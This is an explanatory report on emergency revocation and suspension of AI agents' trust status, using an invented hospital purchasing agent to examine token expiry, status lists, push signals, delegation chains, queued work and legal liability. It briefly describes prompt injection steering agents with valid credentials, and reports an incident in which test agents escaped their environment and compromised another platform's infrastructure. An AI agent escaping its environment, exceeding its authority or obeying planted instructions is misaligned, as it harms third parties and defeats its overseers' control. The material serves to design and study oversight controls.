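# Emergency override of an AI agent's trust status: when it is justified and how it should be governed

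## What an AI agent's trust status is, and what overriding it means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts with limited human involvement. If someone asks about surgical gloves, a chatbot writes about them, while an agent built on the same model can also compare suppliers, place the order and pay. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running technology, attributes the difference to agents' direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services. Such access has spread fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single connection standard.

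An agent can do these things only because others let it. A supplier's ordering system accepts its orders, a bank accepts its payment instructions, and another agent accepts its messages. An agent's trust status is the standing, recorded or merely assumed, that leads others to let it act without checking it each time. Sometimes a person has to withdraw that status within minutes, before anyone knows whether the agent has malfunctioned, an attacker has taken it over, or it is doing exactly what its owner asked. An emergency override is a change to an agent's trust status that takes effect before the usual inquiry, notice or consent.

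In an invented example, a hospital group runs a purchasing agent, which passes parts of its work to three sub-agents. Passing some of an agent's authority to another agent in this way is called delegation. The hospital group is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. The agent carries a credential, a digital proof such as a token or certificate that shows who it is or what it may do. The issuer, which may be a department of the operator or an outside service, grants the credential and can withdraw it. The suppliers who accept the credential and act on it are relying parties.

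### What the standing consists of

An agent's trust status consists of its identity, permissions, degree of autonomy, certification or registration, and reputation. These usually occur together, which is why people call an agent simply "trusted", but an agent can have one without another.

Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegation allow a given action. A supplier may know for certain that a request came from the hospital's agent and still not know whether the agent may place that order. A service can also allow an action without identifying who is acting. For example, a static API key is a fixed secret that a service accepts from anyone who presents it, so the service can't distinguish between agents that share the key or detect that someone has stolen it from the key alone.

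Permissions determine what the agent may do, but in practice they are coarse. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. Similarly, if the hospital's permission is "place orders", it covers an order to a stranger. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, treat this as a lasting problem because a credential captures only part of what the person granting authority intended, so a system can stay within the credential while departing from that intention.

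An agent's degree of autonomy is how much it may do before a person has to check. Perez describes a scale that begins with a tool that only proposes actions for human approval, continues with systems that hand control back when they meet the unexpected, and ends with systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for assigning tasks among agents and people, the delegator sets this level along with the task and can change it later. An agent may receive a strict specification for a narrow job or an objective that it can break into its own sub-goals. If the hospital required a buyer's approval for every order but left its agent's identity and permissions unchanged, it would reduce only the agent's autonomy.

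Certification and registration are records, usually in the hands of an outside body, that an agent meets some standard or at least exists. Few such records have legal force for AI, and Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes one that would: a signed certificate for high-risk systems that states the scope of operation, any conditions, an expiry date and whether the certificate still stands. It would cover a deployment, meaning a model together with its data, possible actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and intended use, within one jurisdiction and field. The same model could therefore hold a certificate in one hospital and lack it in the next. Five scores would decide the matter, for risk, alignment with human goals and norms, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. In high-risk settings every score has to reach its own threshold, so a high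 mark for control cannot make up for missing logs. (The scales for risk and third-party effects must run from worse to better for this rule to make sense, which Saparning's definitions do not make clear.)

An agent's reputation is what others retain of its past conduct. A registry can hold it as a record of past activity and completion rates, or it can exist only in the habits of those who deal with the agent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured this kind of trust in teams of AI agents by how often an agent paid the cost of verifying a teammate. The more capable models checked teammates with a reliable record roughly 60 to 85 per cent less often than versions of the same models without memory did, while smaller models hardly adjusted. Those teammates had a trust status even though nobody had granted it. Withdrawing trust only by changing a registry entry may therefore have no effect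 on a partner that has stopped checking the registry.

### Trust status and trustworthiness

None of these components guarantees that the agent is safe. Trust status describes how others treat an agent, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify that treatment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also makes this distinction and argues that the link between the two weakens as agents operate further from the organisation that deployed them. Inside one organisation, the deployer knows each agent directly. Organisations that share a framework rely on their agreement instead. In open environments, the only evidence is the agent's behaviour, which is easy to manipulate. Cryptographic standards for proving claims about an agent exist, but the paper finds no widely trusted public infrastructure yet for issuing and verifying those claims.

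An agent that works properly can therefore lose its trust status. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for publishing the status of digital credentials, gives the example of a digital proof of a university degree. If someone compromises the mechanism that signed the proof, the issuer may revoke it, though the degree remains valid. Similarly, an agent whose issuer has lost control of its signing keys still works but cannot be used. Saparning compares this to a mechanically sound aircraft that is grounded because its documentation has failed.

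A dangerous agent can just as easily keep its trusted status. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a system for registering agents so that others can find and verify them. In that system, a valid identity means that others can verify an agent's ownership, certificates, published details and lifecycle status, but it does not guarantee benign behaviour afterwards. In the typical attack, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent carries them out with the user's authority while all its credentials remain valid.

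An override is therefore not a judgment about whether the agent is trustworthy. The person who orders one at short notice can see the agent's status and some of its recent actions, but the later inquiry usually has to determine whether the agent can be trusted.

### Restricting, suspending, revoking, removing, shutting down

People use "switching off" for at least five different acts. They differ in what they leave standing.

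| Step | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Someone removes some of the agent's permissions, or slows it, while it goes on working | Identity, credential and the other permissions |
| Suspend | Someone stops the agent's authority for a time | Identity and records, so that restoration is possible |
| Revoke | Someone ends a credential or authority for good | Identity and registration; the agent needs a new credential to act again |
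| Remove the identity | Someone deletes the agent's identity and every entitlement attached to it, in all connected systems | Logs of past actions, if the operator keeps them separately |
| Shut down | Someone ends the running process | Possibly everything else, valid credentials included |

Perez draws a coarser distinction between a soft stop, which collapses the agent's permissions or its access to tools, and a hard stop, which revokes its identity and authorisations.

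Suspension can be reversed, unlike revocation. The report uses "restoration" to mean the decision to give an agent back some or all of its trust status, along with the conditions attached. In the standard by Longley and colleagues, suspension temporarily and reversibly prevents acceptance of a credential, while revocation permanently cancels its validity. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity registry for the agent economy, treats expiry separately from both. When an owner fails to renew, the registry may mark the entry expired or inactive and still preserve its history.

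Surapani and colleagues propose four lifecycle states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Registration gives the agent several things, including an identifier, an owner, an operator and a list of allowed tools. An active agent can use its authority, a suspended agent temporarily cannot, and a retired agent has reached the end of its service but keeps its entry. Revocation is not one of the states because it is an event that happens to a credential and leaves the agent's entry in place. The model is meant to stop operators from treating revocation as deletion, because the audit records that later prove what an agent did must be kept after revocation.

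South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, warns of the opposite mistake. An operator who only revokes a hijacked agent's access may leave its registration and trust relationships intact, which South calls "a dormant but persistent threat". The remedy is deprovisioning, the permanent removal of the identity and all its entitlements. The operator deletes the identity in its central system, which signals every connected system to remove the agent from its access lists. This advice conflicts with that of Surapani and colleagues only if the operator also deletes the logs. An operator can delete everything that would let the agent act again and still keep the record of what it did, and South also recommends audit trails.

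Shutting down an agent, the override most people picture, does not necessarily remove its authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for running agents across many machines, separates an agent's lasting identity from its running instance, so that the agent can restart or move without losing its authority. Killing the process under such a design leaves the credential intact, and a new instance may start under the same identity with the same powers. Revoking the credential can leave the process running, but relying parties refuse what it sends. Perez explains why refusal can be enough. When a model produces a request to send an email, a conventional program that holds the email account does the sending, so whoever controls that program's access can prevent the action whatever the model produces.

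However, it takes time for all relying parties to start refusing the agent. The exposure window is the time between the decision to withdraw trust and the moment the last relying party stops accepting the agent. Its length depends on how the cancellation reaches them.

### What makes an override an emergency

An override is an emergency override if it is made before the usual investigation, however mild or severe it is. A hospital that halves its agent's ordering rate in response to an alarm no one has yet looked into has made a mild emergency override. Permanently revoking the agent's authority after a month's investigation is more drastic, but it is not an emergency override.

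Agents often lose authority in routine ways. A credential expires on a date the issuer set in advance, so nobody has to make a decision that day. Bucci and Lu treat a limit of this kind as part of every delegation, whether it is a duration, the completion of a task or a stated condition. Periodic review changes the terms more deliberately. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of the terms on which platforms should admit users' agents, such reviews adjust certification standards as agents gain capabilities and compliance technology improves.

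A user can also simply change their mind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists both a cancelled task and a suspected malicious act among the events that make a delegator change its plans, but requires immediate termination only for the suspected malicious act. When a ward manager cancels an order for beds, the agent loses one task but keeps its standing with the suppliers. Even ending the whole relationship can be routine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that at common law a principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts) terminates an agency by revoking the agent's authority. An operator needs nobody's consent to stop its own agent. In an emergency, it does so without first investigating what happened, and often without warning the wards and suppliers that were relying on the agent.

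Under *Delegation Rights*, a platform may suspend an agent before full review when the risk is immediate and severe, for a limited time and with logged technical reasons. When the risk is disputed or can be repaired, the agent's side should get notice, a chance to fix the fault, an appeal and a way to be recertified. The event or evidence that permits suspension before full review is called the trigger.

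Some designs do not let an operator revoke trust immediately. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) assigns one of six states to the tools that agents use, rather than to the agents: learning, trusted, monitored, restricted, revoked or deregistered. A tool cannot move directly from trusted to revoked. It must first be monitored and then restricted for at least four hours, so that the demotion can still be cancelled if its trust score recovers. This is a sensible protection against hasty permanent revocation. But the scheme has no state for a complete, temporary stop, so an operator who needs one immediately can get it only if the "restricted" state can include blocking everything.

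### One agent, one operator or one model

An override can target a single running agent, all of an operator's agents, or a whole model. Even the narrowest override may need to reach several agents. The hospital's purchasing agent has three sub-agents, which may keep running after it is stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contractual architecture in which revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, along the whole chain of delegation. Without such a rule, all four agents would have to be stopped individually.

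Relying parties may instead want to refuse everything from one operator, for instance when an attacker has taken over its accounts. They can do this only if each agent's identity is linked to an operator, and often it is not. South warns that open automatic registration, in which any program can sign up with a server and obtain credentials, produces large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable party. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and ended the attack without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI recognised the agents as its own four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could block the activity it detected, but it could not refuse all of the operator's agents because it did not know who the operator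 was.

Overriding a whole model affects agents whose conduct nobody has questioned. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Agents running on them lost their model, however well they had performed, but their credentials and their registrations elsewhere did not change. If an operator then put another model behind the same identity, the agent could lose its credential as well. Surapani and colleagues count a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation, because the agent is no longer running what the issuer approved.

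### The purchasing agent at 02:10, and four questions

At 02:10 a monitor raises an alarm about the hospital's purchasing agent. In six minutes the agent has placed 12 orders of $5,000 each to an unknown account, $60,000 in total. Checking would take an hour, and at the same pace the agent would place another 120 orders, worth $600,000, in that time.

The agent's formal standing is intact, since suppliers still accept its credential and nobody has withdrawn its permission to buy. An attacker may be steering it, a fault may be making it repeat the same order, or someone in procurement may have approved a new supplier the previous afternoon without updating the records.

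Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides the difficulty of such a moment because it suggests that a reliable button would settle it. He says any power to stop a running system requires answers to four questions: what can anyone actually stop (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies the stop (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence (epistemic standing). These questions are easy to answer for an escalator's emergency button. It halts the machine, anyone present may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and no expertise is needed.

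Perez finds poor answers to every question for agentic AI. Stopping the activity at one site can leave it running at another, and does not undo effects it has already produced elsewhere. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the activity. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, and the system may be able to corrupt that evidence. Knowledge of the risk and the harm is split among the developer, the deployer and the user, and there is no legal way to combine their accounts.

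In the hospital case, someone could stop the agent and the three sub-agents and disable the credential, but the 12 orders have already gone out. The technician on night duty may be able to suspend the agent but have no authority to interrupt the hospital's purchasing. The evidence is the rate of ordering and an unfamiliar account. The engineers who built the monitor know how often it raises false alarms, the receiving bank may know who owns the account, and the one buyer who could say whether the account belongs to a new supplier is asleep.

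## How withdrawing an agent's trust takes effect

Suppose the technician on night duty decides at 02:10 to stop the hospital's purchasing agent. The decision has no effect until someone enters it at the issuer and the issuer records that the agent's credential is no longer valid. The change must then reach the program at each supplier that accepts or refuses orders. Work the agent started earlier may still be moving through other organisations' systems. The exposure window closes only when the change has reached every supplier's program and any earlier work has been completed or stopped. Its length depends mainly on how suppliers learn of the change.

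### Four ways for a supplier to find out

The agent sends a token with each order. A token is a short piece of signed data that serves as a credential, and a supplier can check the signature without contacting anyone. But according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks every part of it offline.

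The simplest remedy is for the issuer to give tokens a short life, such as five minutes, so that the agent has to keep renewing them. To withdraw trust, the issuer refuses the next renewal. Suppliers need only a clock, so the method works even when a supplier has lost its connection to the issuer. But an agent with 5-minute tokens renews 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for 60-minute tokens, and has a short wait each time. Short-lived tokens also make the issuer a single point of failure. If it goes offline, every healthy agent on 5-minute tokens stops within five minutes, while many agents on 60-minute tokens would get through a brief outage.

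Tokens can stay valid for longer if suppliers check a status list. The issuer publishes a list with a position for each credential, and suppliers download a copy and look up the agent's position before accepting an order. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for credential status works this way. One download covers many credentials, and no order has to wait for the issuer. But a supplier that refreshes its copy every 15 minutes may accept a withdrawn credential for almost that long, plus the time the issuer takes to publish the change.

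Suppliers can instead check the credential with the issuer every time an order comes in. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but each transaction requires a network trip, and the issuer has to be reachable whenever anyone wants to trade. The issuer also sees each use of the credential, which some operators will not want. Bucci, Caballero and Karp point out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that a race between requests and revocations is unavoidable because the two can happen at the same time. An order that passes the check just before the technician's command will still go through.

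Finally, the issuer can push a signal to every supplier as soon as it records the change. South describes two OpenID Foundation mechanisms. The Shared Signals Framework carries notices of security events between organisations in near real time, and OpenID Provider Commands let an identity service instruct a relying party to end an account's session. Push is fast and sends little traffic when nothing is wrong. However, the issuer has to know who the relying parties are, and each of them has to run a service that receives the signal. A supplier that misses the signal keeps accepting orders without knowing that anything has changed.

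Push revocation needs a backup because a supplier may not receive the signal. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an architecture in which the operator's control system pushes each revocation immediately and every credential also has an expiry time. A supplier that never receives the signal stops relying on the credential when it expires, so the expiry time limits how long the supplier can remain exposed. The combination is sensible, but its detailed protocol is still future work.

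### When the status check fails

Whether a supplier uses a status list or a direct query, it may be unable to reach the issuer. Bucci and colleagues write that most systems carry on by default when this happens, and they argue that a system should instead refuse any action it cannot confirm. They allow exceptions for emergency access, for safety-critical systems and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, provided that someone has designed and justified the exception in advance.

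What suppliers do by default when a check of the agent's status gets no answer matters more in an emergency, because an attacker who controls the agent may also be able to block the check. If suppliers fill orders anyway, the attacker can defeat the revocation by disrupting the connection. If they refuse, any failure at the issuer stops the hospital's purchasing, including orders that a ward needs that night. The hospital could agree with its suppliers to treat types of order differently. During an outage, they might still fill small repeat orders for established products but refuse any order that involves a new account or an unusual amount. That rule would block the orders that set off the alarm and still let wards get basic supplies such as gloves.

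Bucci and colleagues also argue that systems should be judged by whether the enforcement point must have the agent's current authority status before it acts, rather than by propagation speed. That is right for large payments, where an extra network trip does far less harm than a mistake. It is harder to defend for thousands of small operations per minute, where the time before a withdrawal takes effect still determines how much damage an agent can do.

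### The exposure window for the purchasing agent

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the maximum number of unauthorised operations a compromised agent can carry out before its token expires as *v* × *TTL*, where *v* is the agent's operations per minute and *TTL* ("time to live") is the token's lifetime in minutes. At the hospital agent's pace of two $5,000 orders per minute, a 60-minute token that suppliers check only for expiry allows up to 120 more orders, worth $600,000. A 5-minute token allows up to 10, worth $50,000.

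These are worst cases, in which the agent renewed its token just before the technician acted. If the technician acts at a random point in the token's life, the average is half that.

The issuer's delay adds to the total. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a method for revoking delegated authority, gives the budget as *v* × (*TTL* + *δ*), where *δ* is the time the revocation takes to propagate. Suppose the revocation takes one minute to reach the service that renews tokens. The agent can renew once more in that minute, so a 5-minute token allows up to 12 orders, or $60,000. The extra minute matters little for a 60-minute token, which goes from 120 orders to 122.

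The table applies this to the hospital, assuming a 15-minute download and a 10-second signal for illustration. It leaves out the issuer's own delay.

| How suppliers find out | Longest delay | Most further orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token expires | 60 minutes | 120 | $600,000 |
| Status list, downloaded every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 | $150,000 |
| 5-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 10 | $50,000 |
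| Push signal misses a supplier, with a 5-minute token behind it | 5 minutes | 10 | $50,000 |
| Push signal arrives | 10 seconds | 1 | $5,000 |
| Supplier asks the issuer about each order | Length of the race | 1 | $5,000 |

These figures exclude the time the technician takes to decide. Each minute spent deciding adds two orders and $10,000, whatever the credential. Five minutes adds little to the large loss possible with a 60-minute token, but it doubles the worst case with a 5-minute token. Once tokens are that short, the hospital gains more from a quicker decision than from shortening them further.

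The calculation also shows the weakness of time limits, since an agent that worked ten times as fast would place 100 orders in the same five minutes. South considers expiry by time alone unsuitable for very fast agents and suggests that issuers limit the number of operations instead. A credential limited to ten orders would cap the hospital's exposure at ten orders, however fast the agent works.

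A limit on the number of orders is harder to enforce than a time limit, however, when several suppliers accept the same credential, because each supplier sees only its own orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers the related problem of agents that share a purchasing limit. Before each purchase, the system has to check how much of the limit remains and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, since otherwise two agents could both reserve the last item. Someone has to run a shared counter, and every order has to wait for it, so limiting the number of orders across many suppliers brings back the delay of asking the issuer each time. The hospital could avoid some of that delay by sending all its agent's orders through its own counter.

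### Withdrawing authority that the agent has passed on

Stopping the purchasing agent doesn't necessarily stop its three sub-agents. Some token formats let an agent make a narrower copy of its token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. This is quick and limits each sub-agent's powers, but the issuer may have no record that the copy exists. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved" because there is no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of offline tokens.

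*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* offers a partial remedy, in which every token contains a reference to its parent. The service that receives an order follows these references back to the source and refuses the order if anyone has revoked a link along the way. This requires an up-to-date record of revocations, which brings back the delay and overhead of checking. These chains also do not cover agents outside them. As *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges, if an agent copies itself outside the delegation rules, the copy has no derived credential to cancel. A supplier that requires a credential will refuse the copy unless it carries a duplicate of the original credential, which works until the revocation reaches that supplier.

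Even with perfect communication, someone has to work out which agents should lose their authority. Suppose one of the hospital's sub-agents chases deliveries and another books transport. The delivery agent also works for the hospital pharmacy, which authorised it separately. The transport agent runs on a logistics firm's systems. If the technician cancels everything below the purchasing agent, the pharmacy loses track of its deliveries, although the pharmacy never withdrew its permission. If the technician cancels only the agents listed in the hospital's own registry, the transport agent, which isn't listed there, goes on booking lorries.

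Liu and colleagues call these two errors over-revocation and under-revocation, and they designed VERA to avoid both. Their method treats delegation as a network, *G*, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow, or edge, from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. The network starts from sources that everyone trusts, such as the procurement office and the pharmacy. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path connects it to such a source. When someone withdraws a delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

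reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

where reach(*G*) means all the agents that some path reaches. In words, these are the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none after it. If the procurement office withdraws its delegation to the purchasing agent, the purchasing, price and transport agents lose their only path. The delivery agent keeps its authority through the pharmacy.

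A supplier should be able to check that result without trusting whoever sends it. In VERA, the organisation behind the parent agent signs each delegation, and the organisation behind the child agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. Revocations go into a signed log, with checkpoints that expose any attempt to substitute an older version. The supplier receives the list of agents that have lost authority, along with a signed, unbroken path for each agent that keeps it. Without the child organisation's list, a dishonest sender could hide the pharmacy's delegation and make the delivery agent look disconnected. In tests, the verifier rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind.

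The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, producing 500 runs and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then withdrew 1,960 delegations one at a time and compared five rules. VERA's rule was right every time, but this is close to true by definition, since the same rule supplied the correct answers. Rechecking every agent against the complete network was also right every time, but a supplier would have to hold that whole network to do it. The errors of the three simpler rules are more informative. Cancelling every agent downstream was right in 35.7 per cent of cases. Both this rule and revoking everything that one agent holds wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where another source still authorised it. Cancelling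 only within one organisation was right in 49 per cent of cases, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effect crossed an organisational boundary.

It is less certain how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers designed those workflows themselves. They also examined 28 public LangGraph applications written by other people and extracted 47 networks, of which 31 contained a step with more than one parent. They could test the revocation rules only on the 18 that had no loops. In those, cancelling everything downstream gave the wrong result for 54.9 per cent of delegations. Shared agents seem too common for an operator to ignore.

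In an emergency, an operator often withdraws several delegations at once. The system has to remove them all together and then calculate which agents still have authority. Suppose the security team withdraws both the purchasing agent's and the pharmacy's delegations to the delivery agent. Neither withdrawal alone removes the delivery agent, because the other delegation remains. A system that works out each withdrawal separately and adds up the results would therefore leave the delivery agent running without authority. In 39,991 sampled sets of two to four withdrawals in random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. It missed at most five agents, but even one can keep placing orders.

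For a network of 2,000 agents, VERA's calculation took only about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof, which is done once for each revocation, took under half a second.

VERA's main limit is its rule that one valid source of authority is enough. If the hospital required both procurement and the pharmacy to approve the delivery agent, losing either approval should stop it, and VERA would need a different formula. VERA also establishes only who is entitled to continue. If an attacker planted instructions in the purchasing agent, which then passed them on, the delivery agent may be carrying out the attacker's plan under the pharmacy's valid authority. Liu and colleagues accept that a coarser tool, such as revoking everything one agent holds, suits cases like a stolen key. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver the revocation.

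### Why receipt of a revocation is not completion

At 02:11 a supplier's server acknowledges the hospital's revocation. It would be natural for the technician to record the supplier as done. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what such an acknowledgement is worth. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sending system puts a signed message in its queue.
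3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system verifies the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning every program that accepts or refuses the agent's requests, installs the refusal and sends back a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect at any of those gateways during a stated period of observation.

The first four stages can all succeed while the agent continues to act. The researchers prove this with two hypothetical cases that are identical through the fourth stage. In one, every gateway then refuses the agent, while in the other, a single gateway never receives the update and lets a request through. A monitor that covers only the first four stages must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is not reliable in either.

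They then produced the failure on 16 cloud servers. Two receiving systems each passed revocations on to four gateways. A firewall rule blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways, so that receiver kept acknowledging and storing revocations. The researchers sent 225 requests under the revoked authority. All 112 that went to the cut-off gateways succeeded and created real files or database entries, while the other 113 failed. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second installation that the researchers built separately. After they removed the firewall rule, every request failed.

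The failure rate of almost 50 per cent results from how the researchers divided requests between the receivers and is not an estimate of how often such faults occur in ordinary operation.

A further test used an agent that ran on a small language model, worked on files and databases, and could react to what happened. It lost its authority after its first action. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further requests over 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation reached only the receiving system, the agent made 344 further requests, and 145 of them changed files or data. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one model and ten tasks, and only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs completed their task correctly. But an agent evidently has more chances to act when its requests are not refused.

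Receipts from every gateway are better evidence than an acknowledgement, but they don't prove that the withdrawal took effect in time. In eight test cases, only one of which was a real completion, a monitor that counted storage as completion wrongly reported success seven times. A monitor that waited for receipts from all the gateways was wrong five times, and in three of those cases a forbidden action had already gone through. A late receipt shows that a gateway is refusing the agent now, but not what it accepted before.

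Repairing missed deliveries takes extra messages. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, the researchers blocked the operator's channel for 20 per cent of deliveries. Pushing the revocation and adding an independent repair channel let through 0.9 stale requests per gateway and took about eight messages per gateway, while having gateways fetch a log at intervals let through 50.5 stale requests. When the researchers blocked 50 per cent of deliveries, the repair design let through 1.7 stale requests per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, which exceeded the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand. Fetching the log took six. An operator facing a $600,000 loss would accept three extra messages per gateway, but a platform with millions of low-value agents might not.

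The hospital's technician should therefore treat a supplier as open until its order gateways have confirmed the refusal, and should ask for a list of the orders each gateway accepted after 02:10. Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact workflows pause new requests, or check each one live, until the receipts arrive.

### Queued jobs and orders already sent

When an agent's trust is withdrawn, gateways refuse its new requests, but this may not affect work that has already passed them. The agent can leave behind queued messages, timed jobs, reservations and tasks on other companies' systems, any of which may remain active long after it has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation that a cancellation succeeded, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has exited. All three signals are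 accurate, but a queue has already accepted a message from the agent. Another worker can still pick up that message and turn a reservation into a purchase, because nothing checks the token again at that point.

A cancellation command does not always stop an agent's work. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stopping controls in common agent software. Under the Agent2Agent Protocol, which agents use to give each other tasks, the receiving side attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, the receiver may ignore the command and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and number of steps. Killing a process stops it, but does not stop work it has already handed to others.

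Zhu and Wang's solution combines a cut and a fence. In the cut, the issuer retires the current version of the authority so that nobody can create new permissions from it. The fence sits at each point where an action takes effect, such as the gateway that releases a payment, and blocks anything that still depends on the retired version, including jobs scheduled before the cut. Every action that got through before the fence went up must have its own receipt, and every message between organisations must have a recorded end. An agent with a second source of authority may continue only after an explicit switch to that source. Without this rule, the delivery agent, if left running, could use the pharmacy's permission to finish the purchasing agent's work.

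There are three possible verdicts: the old authority can have no further effects, it can still have effects, or there is not enough evidence to tell. A timeout does not count as success.

The researchers tested the method on 17 cases. In five of them, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller intervened. In two of these, the controller only sent a cancellation, and the action went through even though the worker acknowledged the cancellation. In one, the controller made the cut without a fence, and the action also went through. In the other two, it used both the cut and the fence, and the system refused the action. The system also refused after a restart, and when a second process tried to act on a copy of the records it had loaded before the cut. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately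 falsified.

This is good evidence that the fence caused the difference, since the other conditions stayed the same. The evidence is weak for real suppliers and banks, because the tests ran locally, without network requests or payments, and the "actions" were inert records. Zhu and Wang concede that a service which offers no way to query, fence, time-limit or confirm its work can never contribute to a positive verdict. A supplier that takes orders by email and processes them by hand is probably such a service.

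*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed, and that no change of access rights can recall information a recipient already has. At the hospital, a revocation may therefore affect each order differently.

| State of the order at 02:10 | What can still stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent has not sent it | Any supplier that refuses the credential |
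| It is waiting in the hospital's own queue | A fence where orders leave the queue |
| A supplier has accepted it but not shipped | The supplier, if it agrees to cancel |
| The bank has paid | Nothing in the agent's systems; the hospital has to recover the money |

When an order times out, the supplier may have completed it without the confirmation getting back. Staff have to find out what happened to it before they replace it, or they may buy the same goods twice. The 12 orders that set off the alarm have all gone out, so the technician's best chance of stopping them is to call the bank.

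### When the hospital still has to pay

Even after every gateway refuses the agent, the principal can still face legal liability for its dealings. At common law, revocation ends the actual authority that the principal gave the agent. But third parties can also rely on apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads them reasonably to believe that the agent may act. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that revocation doesn't by itself end apparent authority. A principal who has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court applied the same principle when it held a man liable for a trader's dealings with his agent after the man's insanity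 had ended the agent's actual authority, because the trader didn't know of the insanity.

Suppose a glove supplier has filled the purchasing agent's orders for a year. At 02:12 it receives another order, before any warning from the hospital, and ships the goods in the morning. If the rule applies to AI agents as it does to human ones, the hospital probably has to pay. The owner of the unknown account has a weaker claim because the hospital has never dealt with that account and so has given the owner little reason to think the agent was authorised. If the owner is the attacker, there is no good faith either. Revoking late therefore exposes the hospital most to claims from its established suppliers.

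Ordinary notice is too slow for an agent that deals with many counterparties at machine speed. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes building notice into the contract between the hospital and its suppliers. The contract would require suppliers to verify the agent's authority before each transaction, and a supplier that went ahead after a failed check would find it hard to claim that it had reasonably relied on the agent. The contract could also provide that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the hospital's system records it, and could say who bears any loss in the meantime. Outside such a contract, whether an entry in a public registry counts as notice depends on legislation.

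The clause on timing matters to a supplier because, as the experiments on gateways show, a recorded or even acknowledged revocation may not have reached the program that accepts orders. If notice takes effect when the hospital records the revocation, the supplier pays for delays in the hospital's signal. If it takes effect when the supplier's gateway confirms the refusal, the hospital pays for faults in the supplier's internal systems. A compromise would be to start from the time the supplier's receiving system acknowledges the message, so that each side bears the delay it controls. Whatever they choose, both sides need a log showing when the hospital revoked the authority, when the message arrived and when each gateway first refused the agent.

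## When acting before the facts are settled is justified

Revoking the agent's trust status late can leave the hospital paying for orders it never wanted, but revoking it early may stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. At 02:10 the technician cannot tell which mistake is more likely. Operators of refineries and chemical plants already act under this kind of uncertainty. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency shutdown systems as a way to stop processes "believed to be contributing" to harm, so the operator can act without proof. How strong the belief has to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

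The case for letting someone suspend an agent on belief alone has four premises:

1. Some harms grow faster than anyone can investigate them.
2. When they do, waiting costs more on average than wrongly suspending a sound agent, meaning one that works properly and that nobody has taken over.
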